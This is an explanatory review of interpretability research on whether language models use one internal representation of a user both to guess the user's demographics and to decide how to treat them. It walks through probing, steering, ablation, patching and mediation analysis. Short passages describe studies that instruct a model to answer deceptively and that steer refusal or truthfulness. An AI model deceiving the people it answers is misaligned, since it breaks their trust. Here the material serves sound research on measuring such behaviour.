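# Do language models use the same internal representation of a user to predict things about them and to decide how to treat them?

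## What counts as a model's representation of a user, a prediction about the user and an action toward the user?

Large language models often draw conclusions about their users from details the users mention in passing. Suppose a user writes that a friend from boarding school told her about a job opening, and she wants help with the application. If she asks the model to guess her family's income, it may name a high figure because boarding schools are expensive. If she asks what salary to request, it will name another figure. The income guess is a prediction about the user, while the salary figure is an action toward her because it is advice that could affect how much she earns.

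Both outputs could depend on a single estimate of her wealth inside the model. But the salary figure might not depend on that estimate, since the going rate for a job has little to do with the applicant's old school. Researchers can investigate whether models use one estimate for both purposes by reading a model's internal activity while it runs and by changing that activity.

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) defines the wider phenomenon of implicit personalization as a model inferring a user's background from the way a question is posed and then fitting the answer to that background. Its example is the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom the answer is brown, while a user who writes "colour" probably has a black and white ball in mind. The cues can be cultural as well as linguistic. *Locating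 and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) mentions a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" and a question about playground games. The user does not state an identity in any of these cases.

### Inside the model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and it updates that vector in a series of steps, the layers. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ in a form that comes down to this:

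$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream. The attention term brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP term is the output of a small network that processes each position separately. Each layer adds to the stream, so information from an early layer can persist into later ones. Attention moves information between positions, so information from the phrase "boarding school" can still be present many sentences later, where the model begins its answer.

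*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang et al., 2026) studied three small open models in which the vector has 4,096 numbers. Researchers look for a direction, a vector $\phi$ in the same space, along which an attribute such as wealth or age varies, because no single number has to represent it. To find a direction for gender, they commonly average the activity over many conversations in which the model infers that the user is a man, do the same for a woman, and subtract one average from the other. The projection $\phi^\top h$ then roughly measures how far the current activity $h$ lies toward either gender.

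Researchers also edit directions. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction while the model generates text; in ablation, they remove the direction; and in activation patching, they copy internal activity from one run into another.

Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. They caution that even when a direction works, it may be only one of several structures the model has for that concept. Their example is refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing, but this does not show that the direction captures everything the model represents about refusal.

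A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from a model's internal activity. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave three models short introductions such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", followed by the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is". They trained a separate probe on each layer for each of four attributes: age, gender, race and socio-economic status. In all three models, the probes reached 100 percent accuracy within the first half of the layers. The researchers could then apply the same probes to conversations in which the user talked about hobbies or food without mentioning age.

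A probe detects only the attributes researchers choose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no target attribute. It is a network that learns to reconstruct the model's activity from a large dictionary of candidate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers still have to interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may have no causal role in the model's behavior.

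The same doubt applies to probes. High accuracy shows that a state contains the information, but later layers may never use it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to count as a representation: the state carries information about a feature of the world, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behavior. A street map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the streets and also about which ink the printer had in stock. For someone using the map to find her way, it represents only the streets, because nothing she does depends on the ink.

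In the looser sense common in experiments, a user representation is a pattern in a model's internal activity that carries information about the person the model is talking to. This definition doesn't require the model to use that information, which is an advantage because the model may use it for one task but not another. For example, a pattern could meet all of Yetman's conditions when the model guesses a user's income, yet have no effect on the salary advice it gives.

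A user representation can also be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this possibility in its definition, so a state that could never misrepresent a property does not represent it. Errors are easy to produce. In one conversation from Neplenbroek and colleagues, a male user talks about clothing design and other hobbies stereotypically associated with women, and the model Gemma 2 9B infers that he is a woman. Holmov and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure what the model infers about the user, whether or not it is correct. They call this the model's belief about the user as shorthand, and their method does not depend on whether a model can believe anything in the human sense.

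### Predictions and actions

A prediction about the user is an output that states or estimates something about the person. The simplest example is the answer to a direct question, such as "What is my race?", which Neplenbroek and colleagues had their simulated users ask. A prediction can also be the probability a model assigns to an answer without generating it. The same researchers measured the probability of "teenager" or "adult" as the continuation of "I think the age of this user is". Holmov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, including continent, gender and education, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They rotated the order of the options and averaged the results so that a general bias toward the letter A would not be mistaken for a prediction about the user.

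A probe's reading is the researcher's measurement, not the model's prediction about the user, and it can differ from the model's answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some models declined to state a user's demographics when asked, although their internal activity still contained the information.

An action toward the user is an output that treats the user in some way, such as giving advice, conceding an argument or refusing a request. Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes research in which prompts written by women, or by people with lower financial literacy, drew financial advice that leads to less accumulated wealth. The blog post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* tests whether the model keeps its correct answer to a grade-school math problem when a user disputes it. Holmov and colleagues studied refusal by holding a harmful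 request fixed and changing only the intent that the model attributed to the user.

Researchers can check a prediction against facts about the user or what the user has said. An action seldom has one correct value, so they usually compare how the model treats two users who made the same request. Predictions and actions also call for different moral standards. Accurately guessing that a boarding-school graduate comes from a wealthy family is not unjust to anyone, but recommending a higher salary because of that guess might be unjust to the next applicant.

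Some outputs, most commonly book recommendations, are hard to classify as either predictions or actions. A model that recommends a novel is doing something for the user, but it is also guessing her taste. Studies have scored such outputs both ways. Neplenbroek and colleagues had users ask for books or movies "that represent people from my background" and counted which demographic group the answer named, so they used the recommendation to elicit a prediction indirectly. Yan and colleagues asked for five movies at the end of matched conversations, with and without identity cues. They measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the two versions and how many of the films fitted a stereotype of the group, which is closer to a measure of treatment.

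The sensible rule is to classify an output by what it supplies. "She probably likes crime fiction" is a prediction, and a list of crime novels is an action. But choosing the list well also requires a prediction about the reader's taste. If an edit to the user representation changes both the inferred gender and the book list, that is weaker evidence of a general link between prediction and treatment than if it changes both the inferred gender and a salary figure. A model can give a perfectly good salary figure without guessing the asker's background.

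### Four ways to connect them

Jin and colleagues describe implicit personalization with a causal graph in which the user's text affects the response by two routes, through the meaning of the text and through the user's inferred background. Splitting the response into a prediction and an action allows at least four arrangements.

In *shared use*, the model uses one representation of the user for both the prediction and the action. For example, the phrase "boarding school" raises the model's estimate of the user's wealth, and the model uses that same estimate to guess her income and to name a salary.

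With *separate copies*, each outcome has its own representation. The model uses one estimate of wealth to answer questions about the user and another, elsewhere in the network or along a different direction, to give advice. The two would normally agree because both come from the same words, so the model's outputs would look as if they came from a single estimate. This arrangement is worth taking seriously because, as Barez and colleagues caution about refusal, finding one direction for a concept does not rule out a second.

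*Gated use* also involves a single representation, but whether it affects the answer depends on the type of request. The estimate of the user's wealth might affect which hotels the model suggests but not the salary it recommends, even though a probe could read the estimate equally well in both conversations.

The fourth arrangement, *bypass*, needs no estimate of the user. A user who asks for the cheapest hotel gets cheap hotels because the word "cheapest" is in the request. The blog post *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you* reports that luxury wording such as "five-star" changed the inferred socio-economic status in 6 of 10 pairs of prompts, while budget wording changed it in only 1 of 16. So "cheapest" can change the answer, usually without changing the inferred status. Topic can have a similar effect. If a user mentions boarding school, the model can bring up universities,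 elite professions or perhaps England without estimating the user's income.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that cues meant to signal the same group changed model behavior in different ways. The paper attributes this to differences in how strongly the cues trigger a demographic inference and in what other linguistic material they carry. That other material could change the model's behavior without going through the demographic inference, so bypass is more than a theoretical worry.

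One model may combine several of these arrangements, such as shared use for travel and gated use for salaries. Ordinary conversations will not show which arrangement is in use. If the boarding-school user gets both a higher income guess and a higher salary recommendation, the cause could be shared use, separate copies, an open gate, or a bypass in which the phrase itself raises the recommendation. Jin and colleagues addressed part of the problem by rewriting a question in another style while keeping its meaning. They chose this method because they judged that interpretability research could not yet find and change the inferred background inside the network. Rewriting controls for meaning but cannot show whether the model uses one internal estimate or two, so the later work edits the network's internal activity directly.

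### The user, a third person and a simulated persona

A conversation usually involves people other than the user. She may paste in a colleague's résumé, which makes the colleague a third person described in the text. She may also tell the model to answer as a retired nurse of seventy, which makes the nurse a persona that the model simulates. The model's internal activity can carry information about the age, gender or education of the user, the third person or the persona, but results about one may not apply to the others.

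*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes, on ethical and practical grounds, between first-person fairness, which is fairness toward the user making the request, and third-person fairness, which is fairness toward people being evaluated, such as job candidates. Much of the earlier work on algorithmic bias concerns third-person fairness, although people may well use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

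Evidence from inside models also supports keeping them apart. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained probes on direct mentions of patients' race and ethnicity (a group label) and indirect ones (a language or a country). The two sets of probes picked out only partly overlapping neurons. The indirect probe for White patients pointed toward Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in the data. A direction from such a dataset describes how the model processes those records, and it may or may not be the direction that matters when the user is Russian.

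Personas raise a further difficulty because the model writes the persona's words but only reads the user's. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has distinct representations for the emotion of whoever is currently speaking and the emotion of the other party. If that also holds for age or class, editing the representation of "the speaker is poor" could leave the representation of "the person I am answering is poor" unchanged. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that personas also differ from story characters. In a Gemma model, four roleplay personas kept a core of features belonging to the model's default Assistant voice, which story characters lacked.

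Measurements also transfer imperfectly from one persona to another. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to read one persona's preferences among tasks and applied them to another persona. Across 30 such pairs, the readings correlated with the second persona's actual preferences at only 0.43 and were skewed toward those of the persona used to train the probe.

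Experiments on third persons and personas are therefore only indirect evidence about users. They can show that a model has a direction for wealth or gender and that this direction affects some outputs, but whether the model applies it to the user must be tested separately. Even experiments aimed at the user can be ambiguous. When Holmov and colleagues edited the model's activity to represent a different user and asked for a story, the protagonist changed. The model may tend to write protagonists who resemble the user, or the edit may have changed a general concept that applies to anyone in the conversation, including the user.

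## How can an intervention show what a representation is used for?

A probe may detect high wealth in the model's activity whenever a user mentions boarding school, even if no later layer uses that information. Barez and colleagues add that the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies wealth, such as formal vocabulary, and that a sufficiently complex probe can score well by exploiting noise.

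*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model may not use information that a probe can read from its representations. The researchers studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. From the vector that BERT uses to predict a word, a simple probe could tell with 85 percent accuracy whether the word began a phrase. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right 59 percent of the time. After the researchers deleted this information, BERT predicted 94.2 percent of words correctly, compared with 94.0 percent before. Deleting the word's part of speech, which a probe could read with 92 percent accuracy, reduced BERT's accuracy to 62 percent. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much deleting the property would reduce BERT's accuracy. The researchers suspect that BERT uses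 phrase boundaries earlier in the network, so the phrase result shows only that the final step doesn't need them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such evidence on the three-rung "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A probe can support the claim that the representation of wealth in the model's activity correlates with something in the conversation, which is on the first rung, association. Editing the activity can support the claim that changing the representation changes the answers on average over the prompts tested, which is on the second rung, intervention. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether this user would have received different salary advice had the model inferred a different background. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. Most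 experiments on user representations are on the middle rung, and they use three kinds of edit.

### Patching

Activation patching combines two runs of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which for the boarding-school user would go like this:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the cue, such as "A friend from boarding school told me about a job" and "A friend from school told me about a job", each followed by the same question.
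2. Run the model on the cued prompt and save the residual stream at one layer and one token position, such as the last token of the prompt.
3. Run the model on the uncued prompt, but overwrite the residual stream at that place with the saved vector.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally, and see whether the answer moves toward the one that the cued prompt produced.

Overwriting the whole vector copies everything that differs between the runs at that point, including the topic of boarding schools. To test wealth alone, researchers can copy only the component along a wealth direction $v$ of length 1:

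$$h' = h_{\text{uncued}} + v v^\top (h_{\text{cued}} - h_{\text{uncued}})$$

The patched vector takes its component along $v$ from the cued run and its components in every perpendicular direction from the uncued run. If the salary recommendation rises, the component along $v$ was sufficient to raise it, at least for that prompt and layer. Copying the component from the uncued run into the cued one tests necessity. If the recommendation falls, the model needed the cued run's component to keep it high.

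A representation can be necessary for an effect without being sufficient, or the reverse, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two toy circuits. Suppose the cue raises the model's estimates of both wealth and education, and the salary rises only when both are high. Patching the high wealth estimate alone into the uncued run then leaves the salary unchanged, even though the model uses wealth, but patching the low estimate into the cued run lowers the salary. Now suppose the model has two copies of the wealth estimate, and the salary rises when either is high. Patching one high copy into the uncued run raises the salary, but lowering one copy in the cued run changes nothing because the other is still high. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can therefore miss a representation that the model uses.

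Patching also detects only what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which locates the parts of the model that handle the particular landmark, but not the parts that would respond the same way to any landmark. Similarly, patching with the boarding-school pair cannot show how the model handles salary questions in general.

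### Steering

In steering, the researcher chooses the size of the change instead of copying it from another run:

$$h' = h + N v$$

The number $N$ sets the strength, and a negative $N$ pushes toward the opposite end of the attribute. Patching along a direction is a special case of steering, with $N = v^\top (h_{\text{cued}} - h_{\text{uncued}})$. A patch moves the projection to a value that a real prompt produced, while steering with a large $N$ can produce activity that no conversation would.

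Even if steering toward wealth raises the salary a model recommends, the model may not ordinarily arrive at its figure that way. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally use. Still, *Representation Without Control* is right to treat probing and steering together as a stronger test than either alone, because a probe shows that the information is present and steering shows that the output responds to a change in it.

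A failure to steer is harder to interpret, partly because the best direction for detecting an attribute may be a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three open models. A good probe gives less weight to dimensions along which examples of the same class vary widely, since they make the classes harder to separate. The difference between the two class averages doesn't adjust for that variation. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was. So if a researcher steers with a probe's weights and the salary doesn't change, another wealth direction might still have changed it.

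### Ablation

Ablation shrinks or removes the component along $v$:

$$h' = (I - a\, v v^\top) h$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying both sides by $v^\top$ gives $v^\top h' = (1-a)\, v^\top h$, so $a = 0.5$ halves the projection, $a = 1$ removes it and $a = 2$ reverses its sign. If the salary the model recommends for the cued user falls after ablation, the higher figure depended at least partly on that component.

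Later layers might treat a projection of zero as average wealth or as poverty, rather than as "wealth unknown", depending on where zero falls along the direction. Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing activity with its average over a dataset slightly more principled than setting it to zero. They generally prefer patching in activity from a matched prompt, which tends to keep the model closer to its normal range.

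A model may still use an attribute even if ablation changes nothing. The information may survive along other directions. To address this, Elazar and colleagues trained a series of probes, removing the directions each one used, until a new probe was no more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. They had to remove 36 directions to reach this point for information about where phrases begin. Other parts of the network can also compensate for an ablated component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backup components restored about 70 percent of the lost effect, making the ablated component look much less important than it was.

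Ablation can also remove information it wasn't meant to. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted part of speech back to BERT as an explicit label and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 97 percent, which suggests that most of the damage came from losing the part of speech.

### How much of the effect passes through the representation?

For a cue to affect a model's output through a representation, the cue has to change the representation, and the representation has to change the output. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured both effects in two models that control robots. In one of them, reversing words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on the movement the model generated, although the overall pattern of internal activity changed comparatively little. A small change in a representation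 can therefore have a large effect on the output, so researchers have to measure that effect instead of guessing it from how much the representation changed.

Mediation analysis puts the links together. Let $Y(c, m)$ be the output when the cue is present ($c = 1$) or absent ($c = 0$) and the representation has the value $m$. Let $M(1)$ and $M(0)$ be the values that the representation takes with and without the cue. Then:

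$$\text{Total effect} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

The total effect is the difference between the model's answers with and without the cue. The indirect effect is the change in the uncued answer when patching sets the representation to the value the cue would have given it. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the cue is added but the representation is held at its uncued value. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied these definitions to gender bias in language models, measuring each effect as a proportional change instead of a difference.

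Researchers often report the indirect effect as a fraction of the total. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, define this fraction for the probability of a target answer, and the same formula works for a dollar figure:

$$\text{Fraction recovered} = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{uncued}}}{Y_{\text{cued}} - Y_{\text{uncued}}}$$

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, so the fraction can't be read as a share of it. In the toy circuit that requires both wealth and education, patching wealth alone recovers none of the effect. In the circuit with two copies, patching either copy recovers all of it, so the two fractions add up to 2.

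### When researchers cannot set the mediator

Jin and colleagues treat the user's inferred background as a mediator. They say implicit personalization occurs if changing this background, while keeping the question's meaning fixed, would change the distribution of responses. They could not set the background inside the model, so they changed it from outside, using a method they call indirect intervention.

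They take questions written in the style of one background and rewrite each in the style of another, trying to preserve its meaning. They then collect the model's answers to both versions and test whether the paired answers differ by more than chance. For numerical outcomes, such as an essay's quality score, they randomly flip the signs of the paired differences many times to see how large an average difference chance alone would produce. For free text, they score how similar each pair of answers is and test whether the typical similarity falls below a set threshold. All seven models they tested gave reliably different answers to American and British versions of the same questions.

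The method works only if the rewriting changes nothing except the inferred background, which is hard to achieve. In one test, GPT-4 rewrote essay prompts from standard American English into African-American English. One published prompt originally ended with an instruction to support the answer with specific reasons, but the rewritten version ends with "Why you say that?" A weaker essay could then reflect the vaguer instruction rather than who the model takes the user to be. The test could also underestimate the effect, because the model may infer a different background from the one the researchers intended, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge.

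### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates a user's income at \$60,000 and advises her to ask for a salary of \$80,000. When she mentions boarding school, the estimate rises to \$120,000 and the recommended salary to \$100,000. Researchers then patch one wealth direction from the run that mentions boarding school into the run that doesn't. They do this separately for each question, at the same layer and position. The patched model estimates her income at \$114,000 and advises her to ask for \$82,000.

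| | Uncued | Cued | Patched | Total effect | Indirect effect | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income estimate | \$60,000 | \$120,000 | \$114,000 | \$60,000 | \$54,000 | 0.9 |
| Salary advice | \$80,000 | \$100,000 | \$82,000 | \$20,000 | \$2,000 | 0.1 |

The patch recovers 54,000 / 60,000 = 0.9 of the cue's effect on predicted income and 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.1 of its effect on the salary. The direction alone produces most of the cue's effect on the prediction about the user, but very little of its effect on the action toward her.

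If both fractions had been 0.9, shared use would have been the simplest explanation. But the cue raises the advice by \$20,000, and the patch accounts for only \$2,000 of that. The rest might come from a separate copy of the wealth estimate along another direction, or from a bypass that links the words "boarding school" to elite professions. Gated use could explain why the patch has so little effect on the advice, but a closed gate would also have stopped the cue from acting through this estimate, so something else must have carried the cue's effect. In the combined case, which is also possible, the salary rises only if wealth and some other inferred attribute are both high. Patching in the opposite direction would help test this. If putting the uncued wealth value into the cued run lowered the advice to \$80,000, that would show that the cue's effect on the advice requires the wealth estimate.

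Now suppose the advice is \$80,000 with or without the cue. The total effect, which is the fraction's denominator, is then zero, so the fraction is undefined. Reporting it as "0 percent mediated" would wrongly suggest that the cue changed the advice by some other route. A total effect close to zero is also a problem. If the cue raised the advice by \$500 and the patch raised it by \$2,000, the fraction would be 4. Barez and colleagues note that values far above 1 or below 0 occur in practice, so it is safer to report the effects in dollars beside any fraction.

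Even when the cue has no effect on the advice, researchers can steer the model along the wealth direction to learn whether doing so can change the advice. If it does, the cue may have two opposing effects on the advice that cancel out.

### One dissociation or two

The invented patch changes the income estimate a lot but barely changes the salary advice. This dissociation alone is weak evidence that the model uses different representations for the two, because the salary advice may be a less sensitive measure. The model might round its advice to the nearest \$10,000, which would hide a small effect, or it might stay close to the going rate for the job. Refusals are also an insensitive measure when the model refuses nearly every request or nearly none.

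*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example of an insensitive measure. It reports a steering experiment on how often a model answered truthfully when dealing with a rival. Steering at four small strengths produced no consistent change. But the model had given no truthful answers in that setting before steering, so the experiment could have detected a push toward more truthfulness but not one toward less.

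Researchers can address this objection with a double dissociation, which requires a second edit that changes the salary advice but leaves the income estimate largely alone. Insensitivity can then no longer explain the results, because each measure changed under one of the edits. Neuropsychologists reason the same way when one patient loses the ability to speak but still understands speech, and another can still speak but no longer understands it.

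In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a partly crossed pattern of this sort. They instructed a Gemma 2 model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. Using a sparse autoencoder, they picked out features that counted heavily in a probe for truth and also affected the model's answers, according to a gradient-based estimate. They compared these shared features with an equal number that counted heavily only in the probe. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the model's true-or-false answers, against 6 percent for the probe-only features and 1 percent for random ones. By contrast, the probe's reading shifted by 24 percent when the researchers ablated probe-only features and by 5 percent when they ablated shared ones. The result shows that the features a probe relies on most can differ from those that most affect the output. It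 does not show a dissociation between the model's prediction and its action, because the probe-only features still had some effect on behavior and a probe's reading is a researcher's measurement.

For user representations, researchers also have to show that the direction changed in the second edit carries information about the user's wealth. They could check, for example, that activations along it vary with the user's background across many conversations. Without such evidence, the edit would not show that the model has a second estimate of the user's wealth, because a direction for bold or encouraging advice might also raise the salary the model recommends without changing its income estimate. Such a direction is probably easy to find. Even if the direction does carry information about wealth, the two directions might represent different things, such as family money and current earnings,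 rather than two copies of one estimate.

### Minimum controls

Any large enough edit will change a model's output, so researchers need to compare their edit with a random one of the same size. In steering, this means adding random vectors of length 1 at the same strength $N$. In ablation, it means removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions to delete information about grammatical dependencies from BERT, and its accuracy fell from 94 percent to 7 percent. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12 percent, so most of the drop would have occurred whatever the directions contained.

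Researchers also need to test several intervention strengths. The income estimate might start to change at a low strength and the salary advice only at a higher one. A researcher who tested only one strength between the two would report a dissociation that disappears at higher strengths. A stronger edit also doesn't always have a larger effect. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of shared features, the proportion of flipped answers rose until they had removed about 96 and then fell, because the lower-ranked features had been pushing the answer the other way.

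The text must also stay coherent. If an edit makes the model repeat itself or name a salary of \$9, the advice has changed only because the edit damaged the model. Tiwari and colleagues checked for this by counting how many outputs were still "True" or "False", and all of them were. Open-ended advice needs a broader check. Sadeghi and Becker measured how far each edit shifted the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated sentences, and compared directions only at strengths that caused equal shifts. They caution that edits that disturb neutral text equally may disturb a particular task by different amounts, so salary advice would need its own coherence check.

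## Does changing the representation change what the model predicts about the person?

Researchers can change a model's guesses about its user by editing its internal activity. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) steered open models along a direction for race, and the models' guesses about where the user's parents came from shifted from Nigeria to France. Steering the opposite way shifted the guesses toward Nigeria. Other researchers have changed models' answers about users' gender and country in similar ways. However, models can contain accurate information about people that has little effect even on their guesses.

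### Reading gender, race and class

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. To train their probes, they wrote 2,500 short messages in which a user states their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Each message also mentions someone with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." A probe that only detected the word "rich" would misclassify this user, so the probes had to learn which attributes belonged to the user. They added 500 ordinary questions that disclose nothing about the person asking and translated a quarter of all the messages into ten other languages.

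They scored the probes by AUC, which for gender is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen woman as more female than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. At the best layer of each model, the average AUC across the three attributes was at least 0.99 in the three larger models and 0.92 in OLMo. The probes still worked when users only implied their gender, for example by calling themselves a father, and several turns after the disclosure. They also worked on messages designed to make them confuse the user with someone else, such as one in which a pregnant woman describes a poor Black man who gave her his seat.

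The same probes responded to much weaker cues. In Magistral, they had an AUC of 0.989 for predicting the gender that US census records associate with a first name, and 0.984 for the race associated with a last name. When users mentioned one of 50 occupations, the gender readings closely followed the share of women in that occupation, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models (1 means two lists have the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated). Class readings followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 in GPT-OSS, 0.43 in Magistral and 0.40 in Qwen.

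Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the readings with a survey in which 398 Americans had rated 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, by gender, race and class. GPT-OSS put about 80 percent of pairs of items in the same order as the survey respondents for gender and race, and 68 percent for class. Agreement on class was only 51 percent for clothes and 53 percent for music, barely better than chance. The class direction is therefore a less reliable measure of people's associations than the gender direction.

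The associations probably come from the training text. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers sampled 10 billion tokens of it and had GPT-5 label the gender of people described as doing each job or sport. The share of women among those people correlated with OLMo's gender readings at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports. The researchers caution that these correlations don't establish that the text caused the readings.

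It's less clear that such probes work in ordinary conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages that began with an explicit cue about the user, then tested them on real chats, using the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user as the correct labels. The probes scored at least 0.98 on explicit cues, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the chats. Probes trained on the chats scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results for names and jobs show that their probes can detect attributes the user hasn't stated, but those tests used one-sentence messages with an obvious cue.

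### Steering the guesses

To test whether the directions affect the models' outputs, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered along each one at the best layer. They then had the simulated user ask the model to guess one of three things:

- whether her parents are from France or Nigeria (race direction)
- whether her first name is Luna or Max (gender direction)
- whether she lives in the South Bronx or Manhattan (class direction)

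They asked each question 100 times at each strength, and the answers shifted steadily as the strength increased.

All three answers are predictions about the user. The paper's description of its methods calls the last test "neighborhood recommendations", but the question in the supplement is where the user lives, not where she should live. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports steering on career advice, sports suggestions or any other action toward the user.

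The tests also don't show whether steering changed the model's representation of the user or a general concept of gender that would make "Luna" more likely whoever the user is. Training the probes on messages that mention other people makes the general concept a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The paper reports no comparison with random directions of the same size.

Holmov and colleagues included that comparison and used a more elaborate method to find directions. They used a learned map to compress the model's activity at the end of a conversation into a user vector of 128 numbers. They then used a second learned map to add this vector to the activity of a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They trained both maps until the copy gave the same multiple-choice answers about the user as the original. To steer the model, they took differences between average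 user vectors and added them through the second map.

In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78 percent of the answers, compared with 21 percent for ordinary steering with a difference of averages in the uncompressed activity and 13 percent for random vectors of the same size. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in OLMo-3-7B (23 percentage points) and Qwen3-8B (13 points). Qwen's answers were also easier to change, since random vectors alone flipped 27 percent of them.

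Someone who tried only ordinary steering on Llama might have concluded that the model's answers barely depended on its representation of the user. But the maps' high flip rate is unsurprising, because Holmov and colleagues trained the maps to reproduce answers to the same kind of multiple-choice question that they later used to test steering. The edits were also imprecise, since steering one attribute flipped 37 percent of the answers about the other 12.

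### Inferring what the model believes from its replies

Multiple-choice questions may miss beliefs that a model acts on but doesn't state. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization Transluce, therefore looked at what the model's replies imply about the user. If a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model directs him to an office in Tokyo, the reply shows that the model believes he lives in Japan. The researchers call this a revealed belief. They had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge which attribute each reply implied.

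The license reply is an action toward the user, but Choi and colleagues treat it as evidence of a belief about him. That is reasonable if the model uses one representation for both. But if the model infers that a user lives in Japan and gives a generic answer, the reply won't reveal the inference. The researchers also kept only training examples in which the reply matched the attribute they had given the user. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced about 399,000 candidates to 79,000. Many of the discarded examples were probably just poor questions, but the filter would also remove cases in which the model represented the attribute and answered without using it. The dataset is therefore useful for finding representations that affect replies, but not for estimating how often representations fail to affect them.

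Choi and colleagues used this data to train a decoder, a copy of the model that answers questions about the original's internal activity. They ran the original model on a conversation, copied its activity from the user's message into a row of placeholder tokens in the decoder, and asked the decoder which attributes the original model assigned to the user. The training conversations disclosed the attribute only in a system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's first message. The decoder didn't receive the activity from those instructions, so it had to rely on the activity from the user's message.

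They then used the decoder to edit the model's activity. If the model represented a user as a woman, for example, they adjusted its activity in 20 small steps until the decoder's output was "male". They put the edited activity back into the model and had it write a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user. Edits made with a decoder that read every layer could change the infobox for most of the attributes tested. A decoder that read only one middle layer identified attributes about as well, but edits made with it had much less effect on the infobox, even though they changed the decoder's own output.

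In a further experiment, Choi and colleagues found small sets of neurons that strongly affected which country the model put in the infobox (14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea). As they increased the activity of the France neurons, the model became more likely to name France, and the decoder's answer changed along with it. Both types of decoder tracked these edits well, although the researchers had trained neither on edited activity. This makes it more likely that the decoders read information the model uses to name a country, rather than something that merely accompanies that information.

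An infobox states the user's gender, country, occupation or religion, so it is a prediction about them. Choi and colleagues say that editing the representation from female to male should also change which formal clothes the model recommends, but their main editing experiments test the infobox, not the recommendations. Their strongest causal evidence therefore concerns what the model predicts about people, even though their definition of belief starts from how the model treats them.

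### Career and sports advice

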